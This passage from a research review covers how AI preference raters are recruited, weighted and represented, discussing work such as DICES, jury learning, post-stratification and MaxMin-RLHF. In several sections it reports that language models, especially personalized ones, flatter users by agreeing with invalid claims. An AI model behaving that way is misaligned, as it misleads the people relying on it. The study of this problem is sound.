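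A company could publish raters' IDs without their background information and let an approved auditor hold the link between the two. The auditor would release results only for groups above a minimum size. This would protect raters but hide small groups, such as the ten Indigenous raters in DICES, whose judgments may be most at risk of being outvoted. Giving raters new IDs for each project would protect them more, but it would make it impossible to follow a rater's judgments from one project to the next.

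Guideline versions, the source of each label and the name of the base model don't identify any rater, so raters' privacy is no reason to withhold them. Rule writers have a weaker claim to anonymity than raters because each can influence far more of a model's behavior. Anthropic already names the main author of Claude's constitution. If employees might face harassment, a company could record the team and role responsible for each rule and give the names only to an auditor.

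## Correcting the mix of raters and choosing whom to represent

Suppose an audit finds that 60% of a company's raters are men, and that men call a certain kind of message harmful 40% of the time and women 60%. Together, the raters call it harmful 48% of the time. If the company rebalances its raters to match the adult population, the figure rises to 50%. If 70% of the product's users are men and the company matches them instead, it falls to 46%. If the company asks only women because most of these messages target them, it becomes 60%. Each correction depends on a choice about whom the ratings should represent, and the company has to make that choice before it can say how far off its ratings are.

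### What raters are for

Coyne argues that the right choice depends on which of three roles raters play. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the second, evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, which may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. In the third, authority, raters have the standing to settle a question, so the designers follow their decision even when they disagree with it.

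| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the ratings | A rater who disagrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' answers | Has made a mistake |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | May know something the designers don't |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Shows what part of the community thinks |
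| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Has cast a legitimate vote |

In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", Black raters were about twice as likely as White raters to call the chatbot's reply unsafe. If the raters' job is to apply the company's judgment, any answer that departs from the company's view is an error. If they provide evidence about harm, the Black raters may see a danger that others miss, and the company might want to include more of them than their share of the population. If they provide evidence about public opinion, each group should count in proportion to its size. If they have the authority to decide, the groups should also be proportional, but the company then has to accept the result.

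In Coyne's view, this authority comes from belonging to a randomly chosen, representative group and from the company's agreement to be bound by that group, so no rater has it individually. Coyne answers the objection that a company can't be bound by people it hires and instructs by pointing to governments, which create independent agencies and then stay at arm's length from them.

Mixing raters' roles can defeat a project's purpose. A company that screens raters for agreement with its researchers can't also present their choices as the public's. Coyne warns that presenting them that way could make the company look less responsible for its model than it is. Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own.

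Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with raters in a suitable role for each: extension for style, evidence for factual accuracy and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Collecting several sets of ratings costs more than collecting one. Someone also has to decide, under one of the same three roles, how much each quality should count.

### Recruiting to a quota

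The most direct correction is to hire different people. For a dataset about how doctors talk to patients, Xu and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and other raters through Prolific, half of them women. These proportions are suitable for collecting a wide range of experiences, but estimating public opinion would require proportions that match the population's.

Equal quotas also give better estimates for small groups. If only two of 100 raters belong to a group, chance typically moves that group's measured rate by about 35 percentage points on an evenly split question. With 25 raters from the group, chance typically moves it by 10 points.

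A quota balances only the traits it covers. Xu and colleagues note that people on Prolific tend to be younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and that they may expect different things from a doctor.

There is some evidence that broader pools of raters favor agreeable answers less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user. When two answers had different scores, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which recruited in five countries. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer won by 23 points in Chatbot Arena and lost by 2 in Community Alignment. The researchers suggest that representative pools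 could reduce flattery. However, the datasets also have different prompts, answers and instructions, so the raters may not be the cause of these differences.

### Reweighting existing ratings

If the ratings already exist, a developer can change how much each one counts. Survey researchers do this by post-stratification. They sort people into cells by traits such as age and education, then give everyone in a cell the same weight:

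weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the pool

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training data. In its example, the population is half type A and half type B, but each tweet has six ratings from type A and three from type B. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Because only their ratio matters, the researchers keep the type A ratings as they are and copy each type B rating once. If 40% of type A ratings and 70% of type B ratings call a tweet offensive, copying raises the overall share from 50% to 55%, which matches the population.

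The copies contain no new information, and unequal weights make the result less precise:

effective ratings = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 12² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8

The adjusted dataset has 12 ratings per tweet, but they are only about as informative as eight equally weighted ratings. The loss is much greater when one group far outnumbers the other. With 95 type A ratings and five type B ratings, the effective number of ratings falls from 100 to 19, and each type B rating counts as much as 19 type A ratings. A careless or dishonest person in the smaller group could then have a large effect.

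Eckman and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters, where type B raters were more likely than type A raters to find a tweet offensive. They trained small text classifiers on balanced, unbalanced and reweighted ratings. The unbalanced ratings made the classifiers' predicted probabilities less accurate, and the error grew with the difference between the types. Reweighting removed nearly all of this extra error.

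Yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed, since moving a prediction from 70% to 75% doesn't change the answer. Reweighting also didn't help with hate speech, which was rarer, except on tweets the original raters disagreed on.

These results are a best case, because type was the only systematic difference between raters in the simulation. Real demographic traits usually explain much less of the variation between raters. Given the 0.29-point gap between Black and White raters' offensiveness scores in POPQUORN, replacing White raters with Black raters in 10% of the pool would raise the average by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

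Post-stratification also assumes that the raters in a cell are a random sample of everyone in it, as *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) explains. But people who sign up for a rating platform may differ from others with the same age and education. Adding more traits can make the people in each cell more alike, but *balance* (2023), which presents a software package for weighting samples, points out that some cells then have too few people. Weighting can't represent a cell that has no raters.

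### Adjusting for strictness

The Rasch models described earlier can correct for raters who are stricter than others by removing each rater's estimated severity from the scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies such a model to scores given to written summaries.

This correction makes sense if strictness is only a habit in using the scale, but not if it reflects a view about harm. In the earlier example, 40% of group A and 70% of group B called a comment hateful. If the two groups differed by the same 1.25 units on every comment, the model would record the difference as severity and remove all of it. The ratings can't show whether the difference came from habit or conviction. It might help to ask raters what they would want a website to do about a few of the comments. Two people who want the same response but give different scores are probably just using the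 scale differently.

The usual correction for rater severity also assumes that severity is the same for every subject and throughout a session, which Mignemi and colleagues consider unrealistic. The correction doesn't help with simple comparisons between two answers, because a rater's overall severity applies to both and cancels out.

### Predicting each rater's verdict

A developer can also choose whose predicted verdicts to count, using the simulated juries that Gordon and colleagues describe in *Jury Learning*. They worked with 107,620 social media comments with five toxicity ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 people. Their system combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of software that recommends films. The recommendation software learns from each person's past ratings and the groups they belong to.

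The developer assigns seats on a jury of, say, 12. The system draws 100 juries that match that assignment, averages the predicted ratings within each and takes the median jury's verdict. It also shows how many juries would have decided differently and which small change to the seats would reverse the verdict. The assignment can depend on the subject, for example with more seats for women when the comments are about women.

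In a trial, 16 moderators of online communities designed juries. The share of non-White people on their juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and the share of nonbinary people was 31.5 times as high. Ten of the moderators prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The new juries mostly changed verdicts on divisive comments. Two raters disagreed 46% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37% of the time about the others.

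The system's average error in predicting a chosen juror's rating was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. An error of 0.62 is still large when any score of 1 or more counts as toxic. Averaging the predicted ratings over a jury removes independent errors but not mistakes about a whole group.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use jury learning to exclude a relevant group or put racists on the jury, and that a company could blame the jury to avoid responsibility. The system also needs sensitive information about raters. They recommend publishing the jury's makeup so that people can challenge it, as lawyers can challenge the removal of jurors. A developer who chooses the jury's makeup still keeps much of the power, and the people whom the jurors simulate never voted on the comments in question, although Coyne treats jury learning as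 an example of authority.

Xu and colleagues use demographics more directly. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and sends each rating to the two or three that best fit the text, the rater and the rater's groups. They hope that people with similar backgrounds judge texts similarly. On the toxicity data, the model predicted every demographic group's ratings better than jury learning and the other methods tested. On DICES, where demographics predicted little, it did worse than an ordinary Llama model.

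It also needs a lot of data. The toxicity dataset has about 213 ratings for each combination of traits, while the politeness dataset has 44, and there the model did no better than the best alternatives. These results also don't prove that demographics helped, because the model learns individual raters' habits too. In four of the five datasets, the raters in the training and test data overlapped by at least 85%. The toxicity result is more convincing because the overlap there was only 40%.

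### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a pooled reward model's failure to serve a minority. They had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times larger, the figure fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Their method has four steps:

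1. Start with several reward models.
2. Assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Refit each reward model to its own raters' choices, and repeat the second and third steps until the groups settle.
4. While training the language model, keep checking which group's reward model gives its answers the lowest score, and adjust it to raise that score.

The method finds groups from people's choices, so it doesn't need demographic categories. In the test, it sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds, but real raters rarely fall into two such clear groups.

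Across three pairs of groups, the smaller group preferred the resulting model to the starting model 55.6% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for models trained on ten-to-one pooled data. But the new method seems to have learned its groups from equal numbers of raters. It gained only 2 to 8 points for the smaller group over a pooled model trained on equal numbers, and with 50 test prompts, chance alone would typically move a result by about 7 points.

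In another experiment, most simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The method produced reviews that were both positive and short. When two groups want incompatible things, such as an answer that takes a political side and one that doesn't, the method can only find a compromise.

Another difficulty is that comparisons reveal only the gap between a group's scores for two answers, so they don't show which group is worse off. Suppose group A scores two answers 2 and 1, while group B scores them 0 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the method picks the second. Adding ten points to all of group B's scores wouldn't change any prediction about its choices, but the method would now pick the first answer. Developers therefore need a common scale for the groups, and choosing one means judging whose dissatisfaction counts.

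Protecting the worst-off group could also lower safety standards. If a few users are unhappy because a model won't help them harass people, the method would give them priority. The method needs a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override, and someone has to set that standard.

### A reward model for each user

Personalized reward models learn what each user prefers instead of applying one judgment to everyone. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds them from descriptions of individual users. The paper warns that personalized AI will learn to tell people what they most want to hear, and recommends combining it with strictly enforced ethical rules. It could not test its method on the hundreds of conversations a company might have for each user, because academics had no access to such data.

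Experiments with user profiles support the warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invited a model to agree with the user, many containing claims that a good answer would correct. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long, impersonal text slightly lowered it. So some of the extra agreement was a reaction to social context, not to that user's preferences.

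*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored profiles to more agreement in several models but found no increase in GPT 5.1. Both studies changed the model's input, not its training reward. Training on each user's approval could have a stronger effect, because the model would learn to flatter whenever flattery won approval.

Personalization also requires lasting preferences, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers first check whether a user's preferences are stable. Otherwise, the model may treat a random choice between two greetings as a lasting preference.

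### Letting raters deliberate

Raters who answer too quickly may judge better if they have more time and must give reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and its recommendations include asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes an interface that shows raters different ways to interpret and answer a request, so that they can reflect before judging. Its trial on AI behavior involved only five computer science students, too few to show how deliberation would affect a rating project.

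Deliberation takes a lot of rater time. If three raters take a minute each to judge an item alone but ten minutes to discuss it, 10,000 items would take 5,000 hours of work instead of 500. Deliberation also allows panel effects, in which a confident majority may silence a minority with a good point. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) supports keeping each rater's label and raises the possibility of AI mediation between raters who disagree.

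A group does not have to settle on one answer. For AI constitutions, Beltoft and colleagues propose marking a provision as contested if a disagreement over values persists after informed discussion and divides groups rather than scattered individuals. The document would then keep the minority's version beside the main one. The same people should draft both, since a badly written minority text is easier to ignore. A rating project could likewise keep two labels for a contested item, and the model could then describe both views or leave the decision to a person.

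### Language models in place of missing raters

Prompting a language model to answer as a member of a group missing from the rater pool can make its ratings less like that group's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found this effect for minority groups, but only in models trained to follow instructions. When the prompt contained no demographic profile, the models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated people.

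The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a group's ratings, adding a profile lowered the match by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.087 for Black women, and 0.035 for both Asian raters and women. The drop for Black raters equals moving 30% of the model's predicted ratings one step further away on the five-point scale. Base models matched every group slightly better with a profile, which suggests that later training causes the harm.

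The profiles seem to elicit stereotypes from the models. Black raters' offensiveness scores were 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile for Black raters raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the profile for women raised the models' scores by 0.039.

More detailed profiles do not solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of traits with five open models. The best results usually came from one to three traits, and full profiles did worse. Four models improved on toxicity with the right traits, but on politeness four agreed best with people when the prompt had no demographics. Eight traits give 255 combinations, so the best one will look good partly by luck. To find out which combination works, a developer also needs the group's real ratings, which the simulation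 was supposed to replace.

Xu and colleagues added simulated ratings to real ones. This helped with ratings of offensiveness and safety but not of doctors' communication, where people drew on their own experience of health care. Simulated ratings from randomly chosen profiles helped more than those from carefully selected ones, so the benefit may have come from having more data rather than from representing missing groups. Xu and colleagues advise against using simulated ratings as a substitute for people.

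### Whom to represent

The case for relying on experts is strongest when a question has a right answer. The company's safety experts in DICES often saw dangers that most raters did not. If the experts were right, even a perfectly representative panel of raters would have missed those dangers. But the same experts defined the rating guidelines, so their disagreement with raters doesn't prove that they were right. Expertise in medicine or security also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much offense is acceptable.

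For disputes about values, a representative public has a better claim, especially when a decision affects everyone. Coyne argues that developers who settle political questions alone risk elitism and paternalism. But when the public decides, majorities can override minorities. If 10% of people belong to a targeted group, 73% of randomly chosen panels of three will include no one from it, and fewer than 3% will have a majority from it. Majority rule is harder to justify to a group that loses every time, because its defenders argue that people who lose one vote may win the next.

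Affected groups may know about harms that others would not recognize, which is a reason to give them more than their share of seats. Their members can still disagree with each other. In the "lynching tree" example, 30% of Black raters did not call the reply unsafe. Extra weight also gives people a reason to claim an identity they don't have or to exaggerate their ratings, and developers may have no way of checking. Someone must also decide between groups when a question affects them in opposite ways, as a rule about religious criticism of homosexuality does for gay people and religious believers.

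The case for leaving decisions to developers is that the public then knows whom to hold responsible. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak. This is a good argument for letting a company choose its assistant's tone, but a weaker one for political questions, where a few employees would be choosing for people who had no say in hiring them.

Individual users should have the most control over choices that mainly affect them, such as whether a reply about grief mentions faith. They have much less claim to an answer that harms someone else or confirms a false belief. A system could apply each stance to different kinds of questions, with safety limits that neither a majority nor an individual user can remove. Drawing the boundaries would still require deciding who has authority.

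### Which correction fits which diagnosis

The same gap between two groups can have several causes, and correcting for the wrong one can do damage. The table assumes the developer has already decided what the raters are for.

| Finding | Suitable correction | When it would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A group that rates differently has too few raters | Recruit more, or reweight if enough are already in the pool | The raters' job is to apply company policy |
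| Some raters are stricter about everything | Adjust for severity | Their strictness reflects a view about harm |
| People with relevant experience see harms others miss | Give them more seats on a jury | The developer wants to estimate public opinion |
| A pooled reward model fails one group | Train for the worst-off group, with a safety minimum | What the group wants would harm others |
| Users have stable but different tastes | Personalize | The question has a right answer |
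| Raters change their minds when they hear reasons | Allow deliberation | Quieter raters are only giving in |
| Labels change when the guidelines do | Revise the guidelines | The new wording settles a dispute that raters were supposed to decide |
| The base model already had the same leaning | Use more varied answers or another base model | The raters share the leaning and are meant to decide |

Correcting the labels may not have the intended effect on the finished model, as Ali and colleagues' unexpected results for emotional awareness suggest. A developer who corrects the rater pool on a group's behalf should have members of that group, including some whose ratings were not used in training, compare the model before and after the correction.
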